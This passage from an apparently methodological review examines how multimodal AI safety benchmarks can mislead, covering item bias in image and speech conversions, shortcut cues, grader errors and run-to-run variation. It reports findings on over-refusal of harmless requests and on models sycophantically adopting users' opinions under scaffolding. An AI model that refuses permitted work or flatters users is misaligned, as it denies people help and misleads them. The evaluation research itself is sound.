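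Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety in MultiJail is mainly one trait, because the first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second. This contradicts the HarmBench audit less than it appears to, because MultiJail has no copyright category and a second trait can improve predictions even when the first dominates. Zhang and colleagues call the case for a single trait borderline in XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, where the first factor was only 3.3 times as strong as the second.

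### What carries over from languages to modalities

Researchers can use the same method on safety benchmarks by pairing each item with its conversion, looking for items whose results changed more than the rest, and inspecting those items for faults. Results will probably change much more for some items than for others. The percentages do not apply to safety benchmarks, because they come from MGSM and MMLU, which test ability. Poor comprehension lowers a mathematics score but may raise a safety score. The models that Dhar and colleagues tested also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle translation better.

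Converting requests to images or speech also makes anchors harder to find. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests with little sign of DIF as anchors, then checked the procedure on simulated data in which they knew which items were faulty. The table shows how many of the chosen anchors were faulty.

| Faulty items in the test | Shifts in both directions equally | All shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|
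| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

In the worst case, the procedure did worse than picking anchors at random, which would have given about 50%. Translation errors can make a request more or less explicit, but a rendering fault shared by every picture would push most items in the same direction, and this method fails when that happens.

### Why related models are not independent test-takers

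DIF tests designed for people assume that each test-taker's result is independent evidence about an item. Models from one developer often share training data and safety training, and sometimes the same original weights, so they tend to fail on the same items. Two models with the same image component would probably also misread the same picture. If ten related models all fail on one photograph, the cause may therefore be a quirk they share, but a test that counts them separately would treat their failures as ten pieces of evidence that the item is faulty.

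Many of the models in these studies are related to one another. Seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 models in the eight-benchmark study, and Alibaba alone supplied 36. Grouping the models by developer does not remove all the overlap, because the list includes models from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Nous Research whose names show that they derive from Meta's Llama. The HarmBench audit counts Claude Opus 4 twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

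Statisticians can estimate how many independent test-takers a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number per family, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. The 61 configurations in the MultiJail study came from only 16 base models, run with different settings for randomness, so m is about 3.8. Zhang and colleagues report a ρ of 0.997 for overall safety, which gives an effective number of 16. When they refitted their model with one configuration per base model, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. This is almost the same share as 22 of the 61 configurations, but the evidence is visibly weaker.

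Different models from one developer are less alike than copies of one model with different settings. If 80 models came from ten developers and the correlation within each developer (ρ) were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 18 independent models, and a test that ignored the clustering would understate the standard errors by a factor of 2.1. A DIF study needs the ρ for an item's shift between formats, which could be lower than the ρ for overall safety. Nobody seems to have measured it for shifts between text, images and speech.

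Small samples of models make item estimates unreliable even when the models are unrelated. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show one consequence. When they split their models into halves, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in the first half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the second. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. In an invariance study with too few models, researchers could mistake such instability for a change caused by pictures.

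### The study that is missing

Several researchers have built item-response models for tests with images, but these measure ability, and none can be applied to safety without changes. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) divides an AI model's ability into a base level plus contributions from text, from images and from combining them. Because no contribution can be negative, the method assumes that an image never lowers ability. A safety study has to allow for images that make a model less cautious.

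*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gives each AI model two correlated abilities, one for text and one for images. In a safety study, a correlation near 1 would support a single tendency across formats. But the method uses one difficulty for all text items and one for all image items, so it cannot show which requests changed in difficulty between formats. A safety study would need both the correlated abilities and a separate difficulty shift for each item.

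It would also need paired versions of every request, ideally including the typed request with a blank picture or silent recording attached, the same words in an image, and a neutral reading aloud. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart in the same formats, along with a comprehension probe. The form of the answer and the grading rule should stay fixed. *SameFact* (2026) gave models the same safety facts but asked for different kinds of response. Scores based on the models' judgements correlated at 0.817 with scores from a checkpoint decision, but at only 0.470 with scores from an open choice of first action. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring the option letters instead of the option text in multiple-choice tests of ability changed which items favoured which models.

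Researchers should send each version of a request to each model several times. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a single trait generated all the answers, yet the main component explained only 24% of the variation when each model answered once, compared with 73% when each answered ten times. Sending 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in four versions to 60 models, ten times each, would produce 1.44 million answers. That is fewer than the MultiJail study collected, so repetition on this scale is feasible.

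The anchors need outside evidence that they are legible and that their meaning is unchanged. Since any one set of anchors could be wrong, the researchers should repeat the analysis with several sets and report the range of results. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) bases its estimates for each item on the item's structure as well as the models' answers. A similar method for converted safety tests might use properties such as type size or recording length.

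Finding enough independent models will probably be the hardest requirement to meet. If an item's shift varies between unrelated models with a standard deviation of one logit, and repeated runs have removed most of the random noise, 16 unrelated models give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.53 logits for the average shift. That is barely narrow enough to distinguish a large effect on the ETS scale, 0.64 logits, from zero, and testing hundreds of items would require more precision. With 60 unrelated models, the interval narrows to about ±0.26 logits. Few developers make models that accept speech, so a study of speech may only be able to draw conclusions about groups of items.

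Researchers could check for family effects by leaving out one developer at a time and predicting its models' results from the rest. This was the only test in which Zhang and colleagues' statistical model did worse than a simpler method using the average safety rate for each request in each language. If the shifts estimated from other developers' models predict a new developer's results, a fault in the items becomes more plausible, although a loss of caution common to all models would produce the same pattern. If the predictions fail, the shifts probably depend on how particular families process pictures or speech, and deleting the flagged items would remove evidence about those models.

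## Audits of what converted test items contain

DIF tests can flag a converted request, but someone has to inspect the item to find out what went wrong. Several research groups have examined whole benchmarks that pair pictures with text and found many items that a model can answer correctly without using the picture.

### What the picture does in a test item

A picture in a safety benchmark can do one of three things:

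- repeat the request, for example by showing the typed words as an image
- add nothing, because the typed message already contains the whole request
- make a harmless question dangerous, as when someone asks for the best camera settings for moving trains and sends a photograph taken from the middle of a railway track

An image version of a typed test item is parallel to the original only if the picture repeats the request. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes such a conversion of MM-SafetyBench, an early set of harmful requests with matching pictures. It reports that moving the whole instruction into the image raised the average attack success rate by 11.6 points over typed text, but by only 5.0 points over a version that showed just the key phrase, as a generated scene. More than half of the increase over typed text was therefore already present in the key-phrase version.

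If a picture adds no information, like the blank pictures in earlier experiments, the test measures only the effect of attaching a picture. In one pair of prompts from Ford and colleagues, both prompts have the same typed words, but one includes a harmless image. Across their whole set of prompts, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 9% of the time with images and 30% without, while attacks on Qwen VL Plus succeeded 47% of the time with images and 31% without.

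The railway photograph tests judgement about a situation. The typed question is harmless, so there is no harmful original to compare it with. Describing the track in text would also reveal what the model is supposed to notice, as the written cues in *VoxSafeBench* do. The earlier banknote question is a borderline case. Its typed words are also harmless on their own, but replacing "this" with "a banknote" restores the full request, so it can still have a parallel text version.

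### Text that gives the danger away

Many benchmarks pair a harmful picture with text that names the same harm, such as a gambling scene with a question about online gambling sites. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual leakage. They had a safety classifier judge pairs from four older benchmarks, then judge the typed text alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs judged harmful | Pairs judged harmful with and without the picture | Difference |
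|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% | 0.4 points |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% | 0.4 points |
| HarmBench, image version | 30.9% | 30.0% | 0.9 points |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% | 0.3 points |

Based on these figures, a model could refuse nearly every harmful pair without using the picture. But a classifier that made little use of pictures would also produce small differences.

A training experiment by Hu and colleagues gives firmer evidence. Safety training on text alone raised the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B's share of safe replies from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe. Similar training with pictures produced 99.2% and 96.0%. The text-trained model scored about as well as before on general tests of image understanding, so it had not simply stopped answering questions about pictures.

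The researchers then built 2,241 pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the danger comes from the picture. On these, training on text alone did worse than training on pictures and text together. Good results on the older benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a danger that appears only in the picture.

### Cues in image files and in requests

A test item may reveal the right answer even when its text does not name the danger. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that label situations as safe or unsafe. They measured how well someone could predict each label from the image file or the request alone.

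The clearest fault was in MSSBench chat, where image size predicts the label. The test has 600 pairs of photographs, and each pair shares a question that is safe in one setting and unsafe in the other. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels correctly labels 988 of 1,200 cases (82.3%). Of seven commercial models that saw the photographs, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 88.4%. Muse Spark 1.3 (81.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (79.2%) did not differ significantly from the rule, and the other four, including GPT-6.1 Sol (74.2%), were significantly worse.

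The cue arose because the benchmark's builders took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. But the models do not seem to have relied on it. After Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same square size, the two best open models separated safe from unsafe cases almost as well as before. The researchers also checked five of the commercial models on the 212 cases where the rule fails and found no clear loss of accuracy. Those models' scores may well reflect what is in the photographs, but a score of 80% alone does not prove it.

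The researchers also released 88 pairs with matched image sizes, on which the rule is right half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on these pairs, and Qwen3.8-Flash moved from fifth place to second. With so few pairs, differences of up to 4.5 points between the models could be due to chance, and the gap between second and fifth place is no larger than that.

In HoliSafe, the cue is in the request. The researchers measured it by giving each case a risk score based on how much more likely a model was to answer "unsafe" than "safe". They summarised the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If two unsafe cases score 3 and 1 and two safe cases score 2 and 0, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an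 AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Each HoliSafe picture and request is harmless on its own, and the label depends on the combination. Yet Molmo2-O-7B reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the requests alone, compared with 0.874 when it was also given the pictures. Seven of the 14 open models ranked the cases better without the pictures. A HoliSafe score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge the content of pictures.

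| Benchmark | Accuracy of the best image-size rule | Best AUROC from the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 82.3% | 0.500 |
| MSSBench embodied | 51.3% | 0.718 |
| VSCBench | 51.3% | 0.500 |
| ASIMOV | 52.8% | 0.758 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, merged | 58.2% | 0.760 |
| HoliSafe | 56.1% | 0.914 |

The two values of 0.500 are by design, because the safe and unsafe photographs come with the same request. VSCBench is the only one of the six with neither cue.

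MSSBench embodied uses simulated scenes and instructions for a robot. In the 150 pairs with identical instructions, no model had an AUROC above 0.60. In the other pairs, where the instructions differ, the best model given the scene reached 0.82, and another model reached 0.87 without it. A test can legitimately include wording that reveals a danger, but a good score on such a test does not show that the model understood the scene.

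Merging benchmarks can also make an item's source a cue to its label. All 167 SIUO items are unsafe, so recognising the source is enough to label them correctly. Of the 14 models, 13 rated these items as less risky than the unsafe items from MOSSBench, so a model's score on the merged set depends partly on how it responds to each source. A second audit, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), covers five sets of tests and similarly warns that safety labels can correlate with image identity, pixel statistics or wording.

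### Rating a scene as risky without giving a warning

The railway question comes from MSSBench chat. The photographer is above a rail yard in the safe version and standing on the track in the unsafe version. Barrios and Barrios asked two small open models to label each scene.

| Model | Chance of "unsafe", above the yard | Chance of "unsafe", on the track | Labels given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8.5% | 26.9% | Safe, safe |
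| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 1.8% | 70.4% | Safe, unsafe |

Both models rated the track as riskier, but Qwen3.5-2B's ratings stayed below the 50% cut-off and it labelled both scenes safe. When the researchers sent the question without a safety instruction, both models explained camera settings and neither mentioned the track.

Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe photograph the higher risk score in 88.0% of the 600 pairs but labelled both photographs correctly in only 40.0%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because random scores would rank half the pairs correctly but get both labels right in at most about a quarter. The researchers therefore compared the 88.0% with the model's accuracy on single photographs, 69.8%, a gap of 18.2 points. A better cut-off would remove 9.3 points of this gap. Another 6.9 points arise because some safe photographs score higher than unsafe photographs for other questions,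 so no single cut-off can separate them. The remaining 2.0 points come from order that exists only within pairs.

If turning requests into pictures lowered all of a model's risk scores equally, the model would rank the requests as well as before but refuse fewer of them. It would be less safe, but a developer could fix this by making it more cautious with pictures. A model that can no longer tell dangerous pictures from safe ones needs a different remedy.

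The cut-off also depends on how the instructions are worded. Across four wordings with the same meaning, a better cut-off would remove between 1.5 and 10.3 points of Qwen3.5-2B's gap. A study that worded its instructions differently for text and images could mistake a shift caused by the wording for an effect of the picture.

The models' ordinary answers distinguished safe from unsafe scenes much less well than their risk scores did. For 150 of the pairs, three other models judged whether each answer contained any warning. Qwen3.5-2B gave warnings for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for roughly a quarter of each. Yet both models' risk scores had ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly. Some of the difference may come from removing the safety instruction. All the open models in the audit had fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger models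 may do better. Even so, a model can score well on a test that requires a label and still fail to warn users in its ordinary answers.

### When danger comes only from the combination

For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and text. People rated the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent. The ratings can be used to separate pairs with an obvious danger from pairs such as a rooftop photograph with a remark about wondering what it is like to fall.

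Models labelled over 90% of picture-text pairs correctly when the picture or text gave a clear signal. When both parts were safe and only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged the picture and the text correctly when it saw them separately, so it had failed to combine them.

The size of the fall is uncertain because this kind of pair is rare. The study compared 126 pairs of human ratings for it, and most items had three raters, so it probably covered only about 40 items. An accuracy of 40% on 40 items is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The human raters also found these items harder than clearly safe ones, agreeing 82.5% of the time compared with 93.7%. The fall is still too large for chance or disagreement between raters to explain.

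Palaskar and colleagues also tested 17 models on MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and *MSTS*, which contain only unsafe items, so a model can score 100% by labelling everything unsafe. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the highest accuracy on MM-SafetyBench (95.7%) and *MSTS* (99.5%). On VLSU, where about two-thirds of the pairs are safe or borderline, it had the lowest accuracy, 40.8%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy on VLSU, 83.0%, but scored only 49.1% on MM-SafetyBench and 19.1% on VLSBench.

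Because a model can label a pair correctly and still answer it unsafely, Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusals for two models. With an instruction that stressed harmlessness, Gemini-1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs and 62.4% of borderline ones. With an instruction that stressed helpfulness, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%. They conclude that the model relies too much on instructions instead of telling the two kinds of content apart. But the gap between the two refusal rates, measured in log-odds, was 1.8 under the first instruction and 2.3 under the second. The model separated unsafe from borderline content at least as well under the second instruction, but refused both less readily.

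### Hidden harm and needless refusal

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the two opposite errors separately. One set has 1,087 items whose harm appears only when a model combines the picture with the text. The other has 296 harmless requests that sound alarming without the picture, such as a question about violence in a video game. The table shows four of the 16 models.

| Model | Safe replies to hidden harm | Normal replies to harmless requests |
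|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B came first on hidden harm and last on harmless requests, so some of its safe replies may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Gemini-3-Pro did nearly as well on hidden harm without doing poorly on harmless requests.

For 13 of the models, Liu and colleagues also report results for text-only versions, in which Gemini merged the content of the picture and the request into one sentence. Twelve of the 13 did worse with pictures on both hidden harm and harmless requests, though some differences were under two points. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, lost 8.9 points on hidden harm and 19.6 on harmless requests. Losses on both sets suggest that the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when pictures were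 included, since a model that had only become less cautious would have lost points on hidden harm but gained them on harmless requests.

However, the merged sentence states what the picture only shows, so the differences reflect both failures to interpret the picture and any change in how readily the model refuses.

### Pairs that contain no danger

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *USB* that many image-text pairs in older benchmarks are irrelevant or harmless and so inflate safety scores. For example, if 40 of 100 supposedly harmful pairs contain nothing harmful, and a model gives harmful answers to 20 of the other 60, its reported attack success rate is 20%, but its rate on the harmful pairs is 33%.

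It is less clear how common such pairs are. Zheng and colleagues support the claim by citing two earlier papers. Classifier results from Hu and colleagues give a rough estimate. The share of pairs not judged harmful was 9% in VLSafe, 35% in JailbreakV, 45% in SafeBench and 69% in the image version of HarmBench, though the classifier probably missed some harmful pairs. Barrios and Barrios audited 20 situations that MSSBench labels unsafe, all from its "offensive" category, and a person who did not know the labels saw danger in only 4. Twenty items are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason to check that category. The claim is plausible for some benchmarks, but the amount of inflation is unknown.

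To remove harmless pairs from *USB*, Zheng and colleagues discarded any pair that drew no harmful answer from any of ten models. This also removed harmful pairs that all ten models handled well. Average attack success was 26% on the combined older benchmarks and 53% on *USB*. Some of that increase comes from the selection, so it does not show how much the older benchmarks overstated models' safety.

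Results also vary with whether the danger lies in the text, the picture or only the combination. On the public-safety items in *USB*, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 12% of pairs with risky text and a safe picture, 53% of pairs with safe text and a risky picture, and 74% of pairs in which each part was safe on its own. As in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, these groups contain different requests, so the figures do not measure the effect of moving the same request from text into a picture.

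### False gaps and hidden gaps

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of typed requests and would give them to 30% of faithful picture versions. The table shows what a researcher would measure if the 100 picture items had one of three faults. It assumes that the model treats any request still written out in text as it treats the typed version.

| Fault in the picture items | Attack success with pictures | Measured gap |
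|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points |
| The text still states the danger in 80 items | 14% | 4 points |
| 40 items contain no danger | 18% | 8 points |
| The picture adds nothing in any item | 10% | None |

All three faults hide a real gap in this example, but harmless pairs can also create a false one. If the model's true rate were 10% in both formats, 40 harmless pairs would lower the picture result to 6% and make pictures look safer. Pictures that add nothing can also create a false gap if attaching any image makes a model more or less cautious.

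Cues in image files would mostly hide a gap, because a model that learned to use image size could label pictures correctly without recognising the danger. Requests that reveal the label have the same effect. A test with no harmless items can hide a gap or create one, because it cannot detect over-refusal.

Comparing situational items with their typed words alone creates a false gap between formats. Without the picture, few answers to the question about photographing trains could be unsafe, so nearly every failure would appear in the picture version. That difference measures how well the model judges the scene, not how it treats the same request in two formats. A typed control that spells out the danger can also make a model look less safe with pictures, as may have happened in *CSR-Bench*.

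Selecting test items by their results can produce a gap between picture and text results by chance alone. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, whether typed or pictured. A researcher runs 100 requests as pictures, keeps the 20 or so that drew harmful answers, and then tests those same requests as text. The attack success rate on the selected items is 100% in the original picture run and about 20% in the text run. If the researcher ran the selected pictures again, their rate would also fall to about 20%.

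## Effects of graders, repeated runs and access routes

Even a faithful conversion can produce a false gap if the grader makes different mistakes on typed and spoken answers. Chance differences between runs, or differences between a model's chat website and its developer interface, can also look like an effect of format.

### How grading errors become a gap

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in text and the same 90 in speech, and gives harmful answers to the other ten. The grader recognises every harmful answer, but it mistakes 5% of the refusals in text and 15% of those in speech for harmful answers.

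| Measure | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 90% | 90% | None |
| Recorded refusal rate | 85.5% | 76.5% | −9 points |
| Recorded attack success rate | 14.5% | 23.5% | +9 points |

The model behaved identically in both formats but looks 9 points less safe in speech. A grader may also mistake some harmful answers for refusals, so the general relation is

recorded refusal rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

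where r is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the grader recognises, and f is the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. If s and f are the same in both formats, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). Equal errors therefore shrink a real gap but cannot create one.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the example, dividing 85.5% by 0.95 and 76.5% by 0.85 gives 90% both times. But the error rates are estimated from samples that people have checked. If people checked 100 spoken refusals and found that the grader had missed 15, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 22%, and the corrected refusal rate could be between about 83% and 98%.

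### What the grader can see and hear

A grader may do worse in one format because it receives less information. For *RedVox*, Savoldi and colleagues gave their grader, GPT-5.5, a machine transcript of each spoken request. A transcription error could make a sensible reply look irrelevant. They chose transcripts because graders that listen to audio currently do worse.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests the quality of spoken conversation rather than safety, supports that choice. On tone of voice and background sound, the scores of graders that listened to recordings hardly correlated with human scores (0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini-2.5-Pro). Claude Sonnet 4, which read transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", reached 0.88 or more. However, those notes already described sounds that the other graders had to detect for themselves. A plain transcript would leave them out, so a sarcastic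 refusal would look like a real one.

Graders that listen to audio can also rely too much on text. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) gave graders a wrong written reference alongside the audio. GPT-Audio followed the reference 99% of the time in one set of tests when it appeared in the scoring rubric, but at most 27% in another set.

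Noe and colleagues compared graders that received the image with graders that received only text. They ran each version three times on 400 cases, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was at most 3 points. A much larger difference between the two versions is therefore unlikely to come from randomness in the grader.

A grader may not need the picture if it has a written description. *EviSafe* (2026) gave a GPT-5.4 grader an annotation of the evidence in the picture and the correct decision, but not the picture. The grader agreed with people on 92.5% of decisions in a sample of 200. An annotation covers only what its writer expected to matter, so it helps less when a reply mentions another detail.

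### Harmless answers that count as harmful

Many grading errors involve replies that neither refuse nor help, such as a vague description of a dangerous object. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model grader with people on 500 answers from five audio models and found that they agreed on 90.8%. In 43 of the 46 disagreements, the grader called a safe answer unsafe, apparently because it mentioned a dangerous topic. The grader therefore labelled 45.2% of the answers unsafe, while people labelled 37.2% unsafe.

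*SARSteer* concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds, which is reasonable for a single format. Comparisons between formats are less reliable, because speech may produce more vague replies. Suppose a grader labels 14% of vague replies harmful, about the error rate for safe answers in *SARSteer*, but no refusals. Suppose also that a model refuses 90 of 100 typed requests, but when those 90 are spoken, it refuses 40 and answers 50 vaguely. The vague replies would add 7 points to its attack success rate without any additional harm.

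Refusal rates avoid this error. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), a grader agreed with two people on 85% of 180 answers to spoken requests, and the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. The two people disagreed on 24 answers, and 21 of those disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or merely evasive. The grader and the people confused a refusal with a harmful answer in only 0.6% of comparisons. But a refusal rate would show a 50-point fall in the example above, so a study needs to report vague replies separately.

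### Agreement with people in each format

Researchers need human checks in every format to correct for grading errors. *OutSafe-Bench* reports how closely rankings based on its automatic risk scores matched rankings based on human scores.

| Format | Items checked | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 180 | 0.77 |
| Audio | 18 | 0.70 |
| English text | 360 | 0.55 |
| Chinese text | 360 | 0.47 |
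| Video | 18 | 0.31 |

Audio and video had only 18 items each, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.88 for audio and from −0.19 to 0.68 for video. The difference between images and text is too large to be chance, but the tasks differed, since models described the images and responded directly to the text. A rank correlation also cannot show whether a grader is harsher in one format, because adding two points to every audio score would leave the audio correlation unchanged.

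*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) reports its grader's accuracy against human labels instead. The grader was right on 95.1% of answers to questions with an unsafe picture and 94.1% of answers to questions with unsafe text, a difference that could easily be chance. The form of the output mattered more. When the grader was given both the request and the reply, it was right on 97.6% of replies for harmful text generation and 93.0% for harmful image editing. When it was given only the edited image, its accuracy fell to 79.9%.

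A grader can be equally accurate in text and speech and still create a false gap between them. Suppose it grades 100 answers in each format, mistaking five harmful answers for refusals in text and five refusals for harmful answers in speech. It is 95% accurate in both formats, but if the true rates of harmful answers are equal, the measured rate will be ten points higher in speech.

Overall agreement figures can hide such differences. Pan and colleagues report 92.2% agreement for their five-model vote across all formats combined. Aloufi and colleagues report 82% for safety tasks, but this figure averages their grader's high agreement on comprehension with its much lower agreement on safety.

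Another check is to have a second grader judge the same stored answers, which keeps the model's behaviour fixed. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) did this for a test of ability, with 37,826 pairs of judgements. The two graders agreed on 93.4% to 95.3% of pairs in every combination of model and condition. One of the main gaps was 22.6 points under the first grader and 23.1 under the second.

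This is good evidence that the gap did not depend on the choice of grader, but two graders can miss the same things. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), three model graders judged 32,592 videos with sound, and all three agreed on only 62%. Human reviewers found that the graders missed harm that sound and picture conveyed together.

### How the pass mark changes the gap

A gap can also depend on how researchers turn ratings into passes and failures. HELM Safety averages the ratings that two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, give each answer on a five-point scale. In their audit, Stewart and colleagues used a stricter rule and passed an answer only if both models gave it full marks.

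Suppose both graders give full marks to 90 of 100 typed answers and the lowest mark to the other ten. In speech, 75 of 100 answers get full marks from both, 15 get a 5 from one grader and a 4 from the other, and ten get the lowest mark from both.

| Rule | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, rescaled to 0–100% | 90% | 88.1% | −1.9 points |
| Pass if both graders give 5 | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
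| Pass if both graders give at least 4 | 90% | 90% | None |

Each of these rules is defensible. The strict one suits a developer who wants to catch any sign of trouble, but it counts 15 spoken answers as failures because of only slight doubt about them.

Requiring unanimity can also magnify grading errors. In the first example, suppose two graders each miss 5% of refusals in text and 15% in speech, and their mistakes are independent. If a refusal counts only when both graders recognise it, the recorded refusal rates are 81.2% in text and 65.0% in speech, so the false gap grows from 9 percentage points to 16. If a refusal counts when either grader recognises it, the gap shrinks to about 2 points, but more harmful answers would be counted as refusals because one grader's mistake would be enough.

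Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule discards differences of degree, and that HarmBench's original scoring method could give different results, including on whether one trait is enough. An evaluator comparing formats can check how much the gap between them depends on the rule by reporting it at several pass marks.

### Repeated runs and access routes

A model may also answer the same request differently each time. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. The paper uses "modality" to mean the access route, either the ChatGPT website or the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). All the prompts were typed.

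The audit, from August 2026, used 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. Sending each question three times by each route, with and without web search, produced 4,812 responses. Between 6.4% and 21.2% of the questions, depending on the condition, did not get the same answer all three times. The last three columns of the table show how often two answers to the same question differed.

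| Test and search setting | API accuracy | Chat accuracy | Two API runs differ | Two chat runs differ | API and chat differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

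Without search, the API was more accurate on both tests, though the difference on BBQ was not quite statistically significant. Search reversed the order on SafetyBench but not on BBQ. A researcher who tested text through the API and speech through a consumer app could therefore mistake an effect of the access route for an effect of speech.

The last three columns contain the comparison that any study of formats needs. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p in text and q in speech. Two text runs then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two speech runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and a text run and a speech run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

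excess disagreement = (p − q)²

Suppose a model refuses each request with probability 0.9 in text and 0.6 in speech. Two text runs of the same request would then differ 18% of the time, and two speech runs 48%. A study with one run per format would find that 42% of requests changed outcome between text and speech. But runs within a format differ 33% of the time on average, so the change of format adds only 9 percentage points, which is the square of the difference in refusal rates (0.3² = 0.09).

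In the audit, the excess was 2.8 to 4.1 points, so run-to-run variation alone would have produced 61% to 83% of the disagreement between the API and the chat site. The excess is small but statistically significant. For yes-or-no answers, an excess of 4 points could mean that 4% of questions always get opposite answers through the two routes, or that the probability of a "yes" differs by 20 points on every question.

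Repeated runs also affect the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one format. If a model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, a user who asks once in text and once in speech gets at least one harmful answer 36% of the time. Asking twice in text also gives 36%, so switching to speech for the second request adds risk only if it raises the share above 36%.

Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. Their evidence is thin, because the model declined to choose an option only six times, on four questions about stereotypes. On three of those questions, it declined in only one of the three runs. Tests that repeat clearly harmful requests would test the claim better.

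### Sycophancy under four deployment set-ups

Developers often place a model inside a larger program that adds steps between the user's question and the final answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks with four set-ups, having registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data:

- a direct question
- a loop in which the model can reason and use simple tools
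- a second copy of the model that criticises the first answer
- a "map-reduce" program that splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results

One benchmark measured sycophancy, defined here as choosing the opinion that the user seems to hold. When asked directly, the models resisted sycophancy 33.8% of the time on average. Map-reduce changed this average by only 0.4 points because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

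| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

Each model answered each of about 500 questions once per set-up, so there is no way to tell how many individual changes were due to chance. The shifts for Opus and Llama are much too large to be chance, but their cause is less clear. Opus resisted only 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with 46.0% otherwise, but the two rates come from different questions, which could explain the gap.

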